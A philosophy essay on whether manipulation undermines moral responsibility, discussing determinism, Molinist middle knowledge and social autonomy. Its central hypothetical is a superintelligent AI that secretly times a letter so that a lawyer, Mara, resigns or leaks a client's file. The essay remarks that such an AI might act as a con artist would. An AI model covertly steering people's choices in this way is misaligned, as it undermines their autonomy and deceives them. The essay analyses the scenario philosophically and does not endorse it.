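Whether Mara is in such a situation depends on how strictly one reads the mark. If a house is on fire, almost anyone would agree that reason recommends leaving. On a suitable evening, Mara has her salary and her clients as reasons to stay and her boredom as a reason to leave, and she finds the case for teaching stronger. Another sensible person with the same reasons might have stayed. If the mark requires only that her own reflection will lead to one decision, her situation has it. But in a deterministic world all reflection leads to one decision, so only the requirement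 that somebody arranged the situation would distinguish her decision from any other.

Herdova's account also seems to excuse too much. De Marco and Cyr apply it to Carl, whose manipulator gives him urges to snack that he can easily resist. They find that when he gives in, every mark except the third fits him. Carl would then have a stronger excuse for eating a biscuit than Sally has for killing someone the psychologists did not intend her to kill, in some versions of her story where their plan goes wrong.

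### Deery and Nahmias on the source of an act

Some compatibilists think a responsible person must be the source of her act, and in 2017 Deery and Nahmias tried to explain what that means. They start from interventionism, the view that one thing causes another if changing the first, without changing anything else that matters, would reliably change the second. On this view, Mara's decision and the arranger's plan both cause her resignation, so Deery and Nahmias still need a way to tell which of them is the source.

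Let Y be the act, X one cause of it, and W another. The relation between X and Y is stronger than the relation between W and Y if it does better on both of these counts:

1. While the background stays as it is, X predicts Y correctly for more of the possible changes to X than W does for possible changes to W.
2. X goes on predicting Y through more of the relevant changes in the background than W does.

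The source of an act is the earlier cause with the strongest relation to it. A person who is not the source of her act is not responsible for it, or at least not fully responsible.

Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, call the first property reliability and the second stability. An expert darts player illustrates reliability. She hits whatever she decides to aim at, so each change in her decision predicts a change in where the dart lands, which is not true of a beginner. A shot in the heart illustrates stability, since it would kill in many more circumstances than a shot in the leg, which may kill if there is no doctor nearby.

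Deery and Nahmias use stability to argue that Diana, rather than Manny, is the source of his theft. Diana creates Manny to steal money from a wallet. Suppose that just after he decides to take the money, his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets the wallet and walks away. Manny could not have allowed for a message he knew nothing about, but Diana would have foreseen it and made a slightly different zygote so that the theft still happened. Her decision therefore predicts the theft in more circumstances than his does, which makes her its source. Manny's ordinary double, Danny, has no one like Diana in his past, so Danny's own decision is the source of his theft.

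This depends on Diana foreseeing everything, and Deery and Nahmias themselves later argued that nobody in a universe like ours could do that.

#### Five evenings or ninety

If a second Mara would resign on 90 of the 100 evenings instead of five, a letter sent on a random evening would succeed with her 90% of the time. A perfect arranger therefore raises the chance that she resigns by only ten percentage points, compared with 95 for the original Mara. It is natural to think that the arranger is the source of the original Mara's resignation, but that the second Mara is the source of her own.

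Deery and Nahmias's definition does not clearly support this. Suppose X is the decision Mara makes after reading the letter. Once she has decided to resign, she will almost certainly do it, no matter how many evenings would have led to the same decision. Only a late surprise could stop her, such as an offer of promotion the next morning, and a perfect arranger would have allowed for that. The arranger's connection to the resignation is therefore slightly more stable than her decision's, by about the same margin for both Maras.

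Suppose instead that X is the set of values Mara held before the letter came. With a randomly timed letter, the second Mara's values lead to resignation 90% of the time and the original Mara's only 5% of the time. These figures now matter, but in both cases the arranger brings about resignation more reliably than Mara's values do. That would still be true if she would resign on 99 evenings. If being the source is all or nothing, even that tiny advantage is enough to make the arranger more stable.

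Mara does better than the arranger on reliability. If she decided to go part-time, retrain as a judge or resign at the end of the year, she would probably do it, so many different changes in her decision predict changes in her action. The arranger could want her to become a judge but find no evening on which the letter would lead her to do so. Diana has no such limit in the story, and Deery and Nahmias treat her and Manny as equally reliable. Because the arranger does better than Mara on stability but worse on reliability, neither has the stronger relation to her resignation. Taken literally, the definition then implies that the resignation has no source, whether she would resign on five evenings or 90.

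#### The boss and the assassin

Tierney and Glick found the same problem in an ordinary crime. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday and does so. The assassin's decision is more reliable, because she could have chosen many other methods and times and would have carried out whichever plan she chose. The boss's decision is more stable. Rain or a cold might have stopped the assassin from committing a murder she had planned for fun, but would not have stopped her from committing one the boss had ordered. If she failed, the boss could hire somebody else.

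Deery and Nahmias do not say how to weigh the two properties against each other. Tierney and Glick consider several ways to settle the matter and think they all fail:

- If a source must be ahead on both, the murder has no source, and neither the boss nor the assassin is responsible for it.
- If being unbeaten on either is enough, both are sources. But Manny is as reliable as Diana, so he becomes a source of his theft too, and Deery and Nahmias lose the difference between him and Danny.
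- If reliability decides, only the assassin is responsible, simply because she had more ways of killing the victim to choose from.
- If stability decides, a careless driver may escape blame. Suppose he is distracted, hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole might have led to a crash in more circumstances than his distraction would, yet he is still to blame.
- If being a source comes in degrees, the boss and the assassin can both be responsible. But Manny's decision is related to his theft exactly as Danny's is to his own, so they are sources to the same degree. Diana may be a greater source than Manny without making him any less of one.

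The last option gives the most plausible result in the boss's case. In the leak case, it would make Mara exactly as responsible as a colleague who leaked a file after hearing the news by chance, however much the arranger contributed. Choosing stability instead would excuse Mara, but it would also excuse the careless driver.

One could add a rule that shares of responsibility must sum to one, so that a larger share for the arranger would mean a smaller one for Mara. Tierney and Glick note that this conflicts with much of the philosophical writing on responsibility. Two people who plan a murder together, for example, can each be fully to blame for it.

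Deery and Nahmias must also take the hard line about many altered stories because of their definition. If Diana cannot ensure that Manny steals the money, or if a machine that nobody designed replaces her, they accept that Manny may be the source of the theft and responsible for it. Incompatibilists often make these changes, and Tierney and Glick doubt that the account handles the altered stories better than other soft-line replies do.

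### Plans that go wrong

De Marco and Cyr test manipulator-focused accounts by changing the psychologists' plan for Sweet Sally while keeping her just as thoroughly altered. In one story, she kills George as they intended, then notices that another neighbour, Henry, saw her dispose of the body, and kills him too because she now leaves no witnesses. The psychologists neither intended nor foresaw the second killing. In another, they do their work slightly badly and she kills Henry instead of George. In a third, they have the wrong address. They meant to alter a woman called Hallie so that she would kill her neighbour Steve, but they alter Sally, who kills George.

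De Marco and Cyr expect anyone who excuses the original Sally to excuse her in these stories too. Waller's principle doesn't excuse her, because nobody intended the killings that took place. Barnes's account doesn't either, because nobody communicated those killings to her. In the story with the witness, at most two of Herdova's marks fit the killing of Henry: Sally would have acted differently if the psychologists had wanted something else, and she has no comparable influence over them. But the same is true of Jones and Black, and few people want to excuse Jones.

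Yaffe's account does somewhat better, because the psychologists did shape how Sally responds to reasons, including reasons to kill, even if they chose a different victim. It helps less when they have the wrong address, because then they weren't tracking Sally at all.

One possible repair is that the closer an act comes to what the manipulator intended, the less responsible the victim is. Killing Henry would count as close, since it is still a killing. But then Sally would be more responsible if the psychologists had the wrong address, and their mistake seems irrelevant to what she deserves. She would be more responsible still if they had meant to create someone who bakes pies for her neighbours and produced a murderer by mistake.

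Lucky manipulators raise a further problem for these accounts. A beginner in neurosurgery turned Nelida into a killer, and she seems as blameless as Sally. But a slight change in the operation would have ruined the surgeon's plan, while Nelida's own decision predicts the killing very well, so on Deery and Nahmias's account she is the source of the killing. The surgeon was also too unskilled to track her in Yaffe's sense. If Waller accepts the weak reading, on which a lucky intention can still be effective, she can say that Nelida is less responsible.

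De Marco and Cyr combine luck with a plan in two stories about Mac, who owns a machine that can replace people's values by radio. He is driving to his next victim when a bump in the road knocks his coffee cup onto the button. The signal hits Claudia, a kind woman asleep on a passing bus, and she later kills her neighbour. In the first story, Mac was on his way to someone else. In the second, he was on his way to Claudia and meant to change her in the same way, so when he learns what has happened he does nothing more. The bump and the signal are the same in both stories, but in the second Mac would have altered Claudia later if the cup had not fallen, so his plan is a much more stable cause of the murder than in the first. Deery and Nahmias would seem to hold Claudia responsible in the first story and excuse her in the second.

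If Sally is blameless in all these stories, someone can have an excuse even when her act fulfils nobody's plan, so plans cannot be the only thing that excuses manipulated people. But Waller says only that a plan is enough to reduce responsibility, and can allow that other things reduce it too. Bypassing could excuse Sally, Nelida and Claudia whatever anyone intended, and Diana's plan could excuse Ernie. De Marco thinks machine cases give someone who accepts a bypassing account no reason to adopt a manipulator-focused one, but these cases do not rule out accepting both.

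The cases also do not show that the arranger's plan is irrelevant to Mara. Suppose the arranger wanted her to become a teacher, but the letter unexpectedly led her to give up the law and paint. Under Waller's principle, she would be fully responsible for becoming a painter, and that seems right, since the values behind the decision were hers. In De Marco and Cyr's stories, the plan looks unimportant partly because the psychologists have done something much worse to Sally than plan her act.

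### The cost of excusing Mara

Cases where a plan succeeds but seems to excuse nobody pose a greater threat to an excuse for Mara. Suppose Carl has promised not to snack. He has been irritable, so a friend suggests that he eat a chocolate bar, and he does. The friend intervened by speaking, intending Carl to eat it, and Carl did not prompt him to intervene. Waller's principle therefore implies that Carl is less to blame for breaking his promise than if he had thought of the chocolate himself.

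Waller accepts results like this and says the reduction may be too small to notice. De Marco and Cyr answer that the principle then gives no reason to treat Ernie differently from his ordinary double, although many people think Ernie is much less responsible. In their example, Ernie and his double each act partly because a friend suggested it. Both meet Waller's three conditions, so the principle alone does not explain why one of them should have a better excuse.

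The case of Mara's old teacher raises the same problem. Suppose he wrote his letter because he hoped she would leave the law, and posted it when he heard that she had lost a difficult case. If she resigns, his plan has succeeded too. Parents wait until a child has calmed down before suggesting an apology, and good teachers wait until a student is ready before suggesting a hard book. If another person's successful planning reduces an agent's responsibility, people are a little less responsible for many of the best things they do. Anyone who wants to condemn the arranger without accepting this has to find a difference between its planning and a friend's well-timed advice.

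#### Scope

Waller answers that Diana's intention has a much wider scope than a friend's, because she creates Ernie in a way that settles everything he does, while a friend's suggestion affects one act. But Diana could have planned just one of his acts. De Marco and Cyr also object that Waller's principle does not explain why influence over Ernie's other acts should make him much less responsible for this one. At most, that influence might remove responsibility he would otherwise have inherited from earlier choices.

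Scope would separate the arranger that picks Mara's whole childhood from one that times a single letter. But it would also group the second arranger with the friend, so it cannot justify an excuse for the leak. Parents have the widest influence on most people's lives. They usually intend their children to be honest and kind, and they choose homes, schools and bedtime stories partly for that purpose. If wide scope were enough for an excuse, the children of devoted parents would have a better one than neglected children.

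#### Secrecy

Herdova's first mark includes secrecy. Mara knows nothing of the arranger, while a friend who says "eat something" is not hiding what he wants. But friends often hide their timing even when they give advice openly. A mother who waits for the right moment rarely says that she has been waiting, because that would spoil it, so she hides much the same thing as the arranger does.

Secrecy might matter because it stops people from resisting. If Mara knew about the plan, she could put the letter in a drawer and read it a month later. But her resignation is just as certain in the version where the letter reveals the plan, and an account that relied on secrecy would imply that she is fully responsible in that version simply because the letter told her.

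#### Reliability

The most obvious difference between a friend's suggestion and what happens to Sally and Ernie is that friends often fail. De Marco and Cyr think Yaffe, and Deery and Nahmias, can use this to distinguish the cases, because friends lack the power to make sure their plans succeed.

However, a planner's rate of success depends partly on the person. Suppose a friend can tell suitable evenings from unsuitable ones 70% of the time. With the original Mara, who would resign on five evenings in 100, the friend's chance of success on an evening that seems suitable is

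0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95),

or about 11%. With the second Mara, who would resign on 90, the same friend succeeds about 95% of the time. A superintelligence whose predictions are right 99% of the time has only an 84% chance with the original Mara. Success alone would therefore make the friend look more controlling than the superintelligence.

A better measure is how far the planner raises the chance of the act above what random timing would give.

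| Planner | Mara's chance of resigning if the timing is random | Her chance on the evening the planner picks | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, original Mara | 5% | 11% | 6 |
| Friend, second Mara | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| Superintelligence right 99% of the time, original Mara | 5% | 84% | 79 |
| Perfect arranger, original Mara | 5% | 100% | 95 |
| Perfect arranger, second Mara | 90% | 100% | 10 |

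This gives sensible results in several cases. The friend has little control over either Mara. The perfect arranger has a great deal of control over the original Mara but little over the second, who was likely to resign anyway. A version of Waller's principle that reduced responsibility in proportion to this increase would barely reduce responsibility for acting on ordinary advice, but would substantially excuse Mara for leaking a file that she would have leaked on few other evenings.

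It would also excuse people who do not seem to have an excuse. Suppose a woman who has been married for forty years wants to move to the coast. Her husband would refuse on almost any weekend, but she knows that he will agree on the first one after their daughter's visit, when the house feels empty. She waits until then and asks him openly, without mentioning her timing, and he thinks it over and says yes. Waiting has raised the chance that he agrees from a few per cent to near certainty. Her plan concerns one decision, and it is very close in scope, secrecy and reliability to that of the arranger with one letter. Yet few people would say that her husband is not fully responsible for agreeing to move.

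The husband may be less responsible than he seems, and we may overlook this because the plan is kind. To test this, suppose he agrees on the same kind of evening to help his wife cheat her sister out of an inheritance. He would probably get little sympathy for saying that she had known exactly when to ask. Anyone who excuses Mara for the leak because of the arranger's control has to excuse him too, or explain why the superintelligence's close knowledge of Mara matters when the wife's knowledge of her husband doesn't.

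## Arranging choices that are not determined

Mara's problem might remain even if determinism is false, although a libertarian might think otherwise. Suppose that when she reads the letter, the past and the laws of nature leave it open whether she resigns. Nobody could then work out her decision from the state of her brain, however much they knew about it. But the arranger only needs to know what she would do on each evening, and there might be facts about that even if nothing determines what she does. Theologians have argued since the sixteenth century about a God who has this knowledge and uses it.

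### Middle knowledge

Luis de Molina, a Spanish Jesuit, wanted to explain how God could control everything that happens in a world where people are free in the libertarian sense. He held that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. Adams (1991) explains in *An Anti-Molinist Argument* that Molina called this middle knowledge because he placed it between God's knowledge of necessary truths and God's knowledge of what depends on his own will.

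Mooney (2020), in *How God Knows Counterfactuals of Freedom*, uses the example of Peter, who would freely deny Christ in certain circumstances. These circumstances include everything anyone has done to influence events up to that moment and everything people other than Peter are doing at the time, but they do not determine what Peter does.

Molinists also believe that these truths could have been otherwise and that God did not make them true. Bergmann (2024), in *Modest Molinism*, compares them to a hand of cards that God finds himself holding, though nobody dealt it. Both beliefs protect freedom. If the truth about Peter were necessary, his circumstances would force him to deny Christ, and if God made it true, God would in effect be deciding for him. Because God knows all these truths, he controls what people do, without causing them to do it, by choosing whom to create and which situations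 to put them in.

Molina's God is an arranger whose power has the same kind of limit as that of Mara's arranger. He cannot secure an act that the person would not freely perform in any situation. Molinists disagree about how much this matters. Francisco Suárez thought God must be able to obtain almost any free act he wanted, while Alvin Plantinga argues that the best patterns of free action might be out of God's reach. Rubio (2024), in *Still Another Anti-Molinist Argument*, thinks Molinism risks undermining God's providence altogether. But Adams remarks that someone with middle knowledge could probably become emperor of the world without being all-powerful.

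Adams distinguishes middle knowledge from simple foreknowledge, which covers only what will actually happen and would be much less useful to the arranger. If the arranger foresaw Mara resigning on Tuesday with the letter in her hand, its own choice of Tuesday would already be part of what it saw. To choose among 100 evenings, it also has to know what she would do if the letter came on any of the other 99. Todd's exception for a planner with a crystal ball therefore doesn't cover this arranger, because her responses to the letter on those 99 evenings never happen and so can't be foreseen.

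For a similar reason, Adams doubts that there are any facts of this kind. A prediction can be true because the predicted event occurs, but on an evening when Mara doesn't receive the letter, there is no response to it. Statements about what would have happened are usually true because one thing would have caused or guaranteed another, and libertarians deny that anything guarantees a free choice.

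### The charge of manipulation

William Hasker and Nick Trakakis object that Molina's God manipulates people. God puts them in situations because he knows what they will do there, so they behave as he chooses, and the critics conclude that they are not really free. *On Molinism and Manipulation* comes to a similar conclusion and adds that the only freedom left would be the kind compatibilists believe in. Bergmann replies that Molinists already accept that God arranges situations, and that calling this manipulation does not show that it takes away anyone's freedom.

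Dean Zimmerman has a stronger version, which Bergmann divides into two objections. One concerns the means of control. Molinists generally hold that nothing else about the world makes it true that a person would act in a certain way. Zimmerman infers that such truths could depend on things that seem irrelevant, such as the pattern of specks of dust before the Big Bang. Mara might resign if the specks had formed one pattern and stay a lawyer if they had formed another, so God could control her by arranging the dust.

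The other objection concerns the extent of control. Zimmerman argues that Molinists must accept that there could be a world where God could get any possible person to make any choice open to them by arranging the circumstances. If Mara lived in that world, God could arrange for her to take any option she ever had. Zimmerman is tempted to say that a free person is, by definition, not under another's complete control. He admits, "I do not see how to prove this", but tells stories to make it persuasive.

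Thomas Flint, a Molinist, answers that complete control would be a problem for Molinists only if it were inconsistent with freedom, and that Zimmerman has no argument that it is. Flint doesn't think the stories should persuade a well-informed, undecided person. Bergmann agrees, and doubts that complete control is any worse for freedom than the control Molinists have always accepted. In Luke's Gospel, for example, Jesus tells his disciples what to say to a man with a donkey, apparently knowing that the man will then freely hand it over. Zimmerman accepts that this man is free if and only if people under complete control are free. Bergmann thinks they are all free, while Zimmerman expects his readers to conclude that none of them are.

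It would be odd if Mara's freedom this evening depended on what an arranger could have made her do on other occasions, let alone on what is true of other possible people. But Zimmerman's version draws attention to how her character can limit an arranger over her life as a whole. If there is no evening on which she would leak a client's file, the arranger cannot get her to leak it, whereas in Zimmerman's world nobody's character sets any such limit.

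### Whether she could have stayed

Flint also argues that people keep the power to do otherwise. Suppose it is true that Mara would freely resign if the letter came on Tuesday. It comes on Tuesday, and she freely resigns. Because she resigns freely, she could have stayed, and if she had, it would have been false that she would resign if the letter came on Tuesday. So she had power over whether the claim the arranger relied on was true.

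Flint grants that this power extends only to situations that actually arise, so Mara has no power over what is true of the other 99 evenings. The arranger needed only one of the five suitable evenings, and Mara could do nothing about the other four.

Hasker argues that Molinists cannot claim even this much power for people, and Adams has simplified his argument. Adams starts from God's decision to create people, but his reasoning can be adapted to Mara:

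1. The arranger sends the letter on Tuesday because it is true that she would resign if it came then.
2. Mara reads the letter on Tuesday because the arranger sent it.
3. She resigns partly because she has read the letter.
4. So the truth that she would resign comes before her decision in the order of explanation.
5. If she decides freely, nothing that rules out her staying can come before her decision in that order.
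6. So she does not decide freely.

Adams calls the principle in step 5 easily the most debatable assumption in his argument. Compatibilists reject it because in a deterministic world the causes of a decision always rule out the alternatives. A Molinist can also reject it and hold that Mara's decision helps explain why it was true that she would resign. Adams finds this circular explanation implausible, since her decision would explain a truth that the arranger had already used to bring the decision about. Climenhaga and Rubio also argue in *Molinism* that people would not be free if Molinism were true, using the example of Eve sinning when the serpent tempts her.

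If the adapted argument works, it applies to Mara but not to a colleague who leaks a file after hearing some news by chance, because no truth about what the colleague would do explains why the news reached her. This difference doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, since a mindless sorting machine that posted letters whenever a perfect predictor lit up would take away Mara's freedom just as effectively. But the argument works only if there are facts about what Mara would freely do, and only for someone who already accepts a strict libertarian condition on freedom.

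### What a superintelligence would lack

Bergmann answers the objection about dust by proposing that God cannot control a free choice through things that have no effect on the person's mental states. People choose in light of what they think and feel, and ancient dust affects neither. This reply doesn't depend on anything special about God. Mara's arranger satisfies the condition, because both the letter and the sort of week she has had affect her state of mind. But Petrov's porridge satisfies it too, so the condition rules out magical control without distinguishing a reason to resign from a bad night's sleep.

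Flint's point about the power to do otherwise doesn't depend on who does the arranging either, but Bergmann's defence of God's conduct does. He thinks the word "manipulation" suggests bad motives and a lack of respect, neither of which applies to God. Parents sometimes rightly steer their children's free choices, though even well-meaning parents can go too far. Bergmann thinks God's rights as creator make other kinds of control appropriate, and that a perfect being would not go too far. People who know that such a God is in control can also trust that everything will end well.

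A superintelligence did not create Mara and has no creator's rights over her. She also can't assume that it is perfectly good or that its plan will end well for her. Bergmann's reasons for thinking that God does no wrong therefore don't apply to it, but his warning about well-meaning parents does. These differences affect whether the arranger wrongs Mara, not whether she decides freely, since a wicked arranger and a perfect one might arrange the same evening for her.

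Mooney suggests that God is directly aware of every fact, including what people would freely do, somewhat as we are aware of our own thoughts. A superintelligence would also lack this awareness, so it would have to infer what Mara would do from evidence about her brain, her past and other people. If nothing determines her choice, no amount of such evidence can make the inference certain.

The superintelligence would then be more like the God of open theism, who does not know for certain what people will freely do. Bergmann points out that even this God would know everyone's motives, weaknesses and histories, and could alter their surroundings. Such a God would have far more of the kind of power that parents have over children and con artists have over their victims. Bergmann concludes that open theists, including Zimmerman, should accept that a good God may exercise a great deal of control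 over free people. This argument also relies on God's goodness, whereas an AI with the same abilities might use them as a con artist would.

### Victims who could have done otherwise

Other philosophers have reached the same question by removing determinism from the familiar manipulation cases. Some versions by Mele and Kearns give the agent a small chance of being incapacitated. The agent's only alternative to doing what the manipulator planned is then to collapse, which is not the kind of alternative libertarians want people to have.

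De Marco and Cyr adapt a better case from Mele. Paru is as kind as Sweet Sally until manipulators alter her in much the same way as Sally. She dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Until the moment she decides, the past and the laws leave open whether she will choose to kill Peter, choose to kill Pecker or fall unconscious. She chooses to kill Peter. Although nothing determined this choice and she could have chosen differently, anyone who excuses Sally will probably want to excuse Paru too. A libertarian might object that Paru had no decent option, but in Matt King's version the victim can choose well or badly.

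King uses such cases against libertarians who offer manipulation arguments. They need to explain why the victim is not responsible, and he thinks they cannot do so without undermining their argument. If they say that manipulation excuses the victim, the excuse does not extend to people whom nobody manipulated, as he says of Plum. If they say that the victim is not the true source of the act, they need an account on which nobody in a deterministic world is the source of their acts but some people in an indeterministic world can be. Compatibilists have no reason to accept such an account.

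Cyr replied in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* (2016) that incompatibilists need not defend their judgement about the victim further. This seems fair, since a judgement about a case can be evidence before anyone has explained it. But then libertarians who rely on their reaction to Sally have to take their reaction to Paru just as seriously. Paru's case counts only against libertarian accounts on which she is responsible. It does not show that nobody is responsible in an indeterministic world, because most people there have not had their values replaced.

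#### Cyr's undetermined Ernie

In *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, Cyr tries to build a single case that satisfies all the main libertarian accounts. Haji and Cuypers had already imagined a neurologist who turns Jenny, a painter, into the psychological twin of a computer hacker. Jenny then steals money from a bank. But some libertarians require a person's motives to have the right kind of history, and Jenny's motives lack it. Cyr avoids this problem by returning to the case of Diana and the zygote.

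Diana's world is now indeterministic. She designs Ernie so that he will have the beliefs, desires and values she wants before he makes any morally important decision. This makes it more likely, but not certain, that he will live exactly as she plans and perform a particular act at the age of thirty. She also secretly arranges his circumstances. For example, she makes him ill before a party where he would have met the love of his life, because that meeting would have made the planned act unthinkable. She will destroy him immediately if he ever departs from the plan, but he never does.

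Cyr's Ernie meets the requirements of leading libertarian theories. Kane requires a person to make some undetermined choices that shape his character, such as choices between duty and self-interest, and Ernie makes several. On Timothy O'Connor's theory, a free person directly causes his own intention to act, and Ernie does this. Carl Ginet holds that a free decision can be uncaused if the person is rational and nothing determines or compels him, and Ernie's decision can satisfy these conditions. If Ernie is not responsible, all three accounts are mistaken. Cyr argues only that anyone who uses the original Ernie against compatibilists should also worry about this one. He does not himself share the judgement that this Ernie lacks responsibility.

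The obvious libertarian answer is that this Ernie could have done otherwise. Cyr replies that if this is what matters, the original story was about determinism's threat to alternatives, and Diana's planning added nothing. Compatibilists already have replies to that threat, including Frankfurt's. Cyr suspects that people are disturbed by the thought of someone unwittingly serving another's ends, which is just as disturbing when the victim's choices are undetermined. Neal Tognazzini similarly thinks libertarians would still worry if a manipulator made an act only 99% likely, because the victim's acts and values would seem to be at someone else's mercy.

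De Marco and Cyr are less confident in their later survey. They know of no other undetermined case in which the manipulator designs the victim from the start. They think it is hard to write one whose victim meets the usual libertarian conditions but still seems not to be responsible. Without a convincing example, cases like Paru's may show that libertarians face the same problem as compatibilists only when the manipulation happens mid-life.

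Suppose Ernie makes 20 important choices and has an 80% chance each time of choosing as Diana wants. He will follow the whole plan only about 1% of the time, so she will almost certainly have to destroy him. She has much less power over how he chooses than over whether he lives. If she raises each chance to 99%, he follows the whole plan about 82% of the time, and she looks much more like a manipulator. But Kane could then ask whether Ernie faces the kind of difficult choices that shape a character.

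### Knowing only the odds

If Mara's choices are undetermined, there may be no facts about what she would do, and so none for the arranger to know, a possibility Bergmann takes seriously. On the account he uses, "She would resign if the letter came on Tuesday" is true only if she resigns in all the possible worlds most like ours in which it comes then. If she resigns in some of those worlds and stays in others, she might do either, so it is false that she would resign and also false that she would stay. An arranger who faced only choices like this would have to work with probabilities.

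Suppose Mara has a 60% chance of resigning on each of five evenings and about a 2% chance on each of the rest. A letter sent at random would still succeed about 5% of the time, but an arranger that knew all the probabilities could raise this to 60%. It could not do better with a single letter, because there would be nothing more to know. This arranger fails when Mara exercises a freedom she really has, whereas the fallible predictor in the earlier calculation failed because of its ignorance.

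This makes a large difference on two of the libertarian arguments above. A 60% chance of resigning doesn't rule out her staying, so Adams's principle gives no reason to call her unfree. The arranger would also have good reason to be nervous while she reads, as Todd thinks a planner should be if the other person is free.

But manipulators do not need certainty, as De Marco and Cyr argue against Deery and Nahmias. Garnett agrees in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, and uses two principles to raise a problem for many libertarians. First, a free act must be influenced in some way by what the person wants or values. Second, an act can be free even when such motives influence it very strongly. Nobody chooses all their own motives, so a manipulator could have supplied some of them, and those motives could make the act very likely. A libertarian who denies the second principle has to say that having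 overwhelming reasons to do something makes a person less free in doing it.

Garnett still thinks infallible control seems worse than reliable control, and that compatibilists should explain why. He suggests that the more someone's influence raises the probability of what another person does, the more that other person is subject to the influencer's will. If he is right, people are most subject to the will of an arranger that is certain to succeed, and less subject to the will of one with a 60% chance of success.

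An arranger can also try again after a failure. Roger Clarke describes Brown, who wants Smith to buy eggs from caged hens. Whenever Smith picks the better eggs, Brown erases her memory of choosing and has her choose again. Clarke thinks Smith is bound to pick the caged-hen eggs eventually and is not responsible when she does. Cyr disagrees and doesn't think this case raises the same problem as Ernie's, because Brown has given Smith no new values or desires and she can pick the better eggs every time.

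A single letter gives Mara no new values either. But Brown does nothing to make Smith more likely to choose the cheaper eggs on any one attempt, while the arranger picks the evening when Mara is most likely to resign. The arranger therefore has more influence over Mara's decision than Brown has over Smith's, though it hasn't shaped her character as Diana shaped Ernie's.

### Determinism or the arranger

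In two versions of the story, Mara hears the same true news and leaks a client's file. In the first, her world is deterministic, and an imperfect predictor gives the arranger an 84% chance of picking an evening on which she will leak it. In the second, her choice is undetermined, and the arranger knows she has an 84% chance of leaking it on the evening it picks. The table shows how people with different views would judge her and a colleague who does the same after hearing the news by chance.

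| What excuses people | Mara, determined | Colleague, determined | Mara, undetermined | Colleague, undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism only | Not to blame | Not to blame | To blame | To blame |
| Another agent's successful plan only | Less to blame | To blame | Less to blame | To blame |
| Either determinism or such a plan | Not to blame | Not to blame | Less to blame | To blame |
| Neither, if their values and reasoning are intact | To blame | To blame | To blame | To blame |
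| Nobody ever deserves blame | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame |

If determinism is false, Mara loses an excuse she would have shared with her colleague, but she may still have one that comes from the arranger's plan. Determinism and arrangement are therefore separate threats to responsibility, and someone might worry about only one of them.

When the arranger sets up only one evening, the case for excusing Mara, whose choices are undetermined, is weak. She acts on her own values, and she really could have kept the file private. The case is stronger if the arranger has been picking her situations since childhood, because the arranger then resembles Cyr's Diana, who keeps Ernie away from the party. Unlike Diana, the arranger would not need to threaten to destroy anyone. If Mara made a choice it didn't expect, it could adjust the books, friends and opportunities that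 came next and still have a good chance of producing the adult it wanted.

Cyr concludes that manipulation arguments divide people who believe in freedom and responsibility from sceptics, rather than compatibilists from incompatibilists. Paru's case makes this plausible for mid-life manipulation. Pereboom can accept the result because he already rejects most libertarian accounts, and so can Mickelson, who thinks the real problem is luck. But a libertarian like Kane cannot use Sally's case to argue that determinism takes away responsibility unless he can explain why Paru seems to lack it too.

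Ernie's case is less settled because leaving his choices undetermined also weakens Diana's control over them. If people then become more willing to blame him, a libertarian could say that determinism had excused him, while a compatibilist could say that Diana's control had. As long as both change together, people's reactions cannot show which of the two excused him.

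## Freedom from another's control as distinct from responsibility

The feeling that Diana has taken something from Ernie may be right even if he deserves full blame for what he does. People want to run their own lives as well as to deserve praise, and a person could lose control of their life to someone else and still have no excuse for their actions.

Fischer separates responsibility from autonomy in a chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010). He thinks that nobody can act autonomously without being morally responsible, but that someone can be responsible without being autonomous. An autonomous person also listens to her own voice, or is guided from within, though Fischer admits that these metaphors are hard to make precise. Some philosophers have wanted to add a requirement to Frankfurt's account, that a free person acts on what she thinks she has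 good reason to do. Fischer objects that weak-willed people, who act against their own better judgement, are still responsible, so the requirement is wrong for responsibility, though something like it might be right for autonomy. He thinks Frankfurt's own work shifted from one subject to the other, and calls this "mission creep".

Distinguishing autonomy from responsibility lets compatibilists explain the unease about Ernie without excusing him. Readers may be mistaking his lack of autonomy for a lack of responsibility. But compatibilists then have to explain why he lacks autonomy, since he endorses his desires and thinks for himself. Christman would ask how Ernie sees his own past, whereas Garnett looks at Ernie's relationship to Diana.

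### Subjection to a foreign will

Garnett says that Ernie lacks social autonomy, which is freedom from subjection to other people's wills. Social autonomy is part of a good life, and slaves, cult members and victims of domestic abuse have too little of it. People need enough of it, but not as much as possible, because love and friendship matter too.

One person gets another to do something when she acts in order to bring it about and succeeds. She can do this by changing the other's options, as threats and offers do, or by changing what the other wants or how the other responds to reasons. Garnett works out a condition only for the second way. In getting B to do something, A does not subject B to A's will if:

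1. B is capable of understanding that A intends to get B to do it by certain means; and
2. if B knew this, B would not repudiate A's intention.

He adds that B's acceptance must not itself come from subjection to a foreign will. The same condition has to test this, and he requires that repeating the test give a definite answer. If A gets B to act and the condition is not met, B is subject to A's will.

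Most people welcome good arguments, so persuading them rationally rarely subjects them to another person's will. But whether influence does this depends on more than the method used. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help him quit is not subject to the hypnotist's will. A believer who cares more about her faith than about evidence is subject to another person's will if that person forces atheist arguments on her and they persuade her.

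Mara's case does not fit neatly into either of Garnett's categories, because the arranger neither gives her a new option nor implants a preference. But it affects how she responds to the idea of teaching by choosing when she meets it, so it seems fair to extend the condition to her. Whether she meets it then depends on what she would think if she knew that a superintelligence had picked that evening because she would resign if the idea came to her then. Garnett requires her to accept the means as well as the end. If she loves teaching but rejects the timing, she is subject to the arranger's will, although her wish to teach could still pass Christman's test.

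Garnett's addition also closes a gap in Christman's test, which an arranger could pass by choosing a path on which Mara would learn the truth and not mind. Under Garnett's condition, her contentment counts only if she would also accept having been led to it, would accept having been led to that acceptance, and so on. If the arranger brought about her acceptance at every stage, none of her answers is independent of the arranger. Garnett also requires that she can understand the means, but does not specify how much of them she has to understand. Mara can understand that something waited for a suitable evening, but probably not the calculation that found one.

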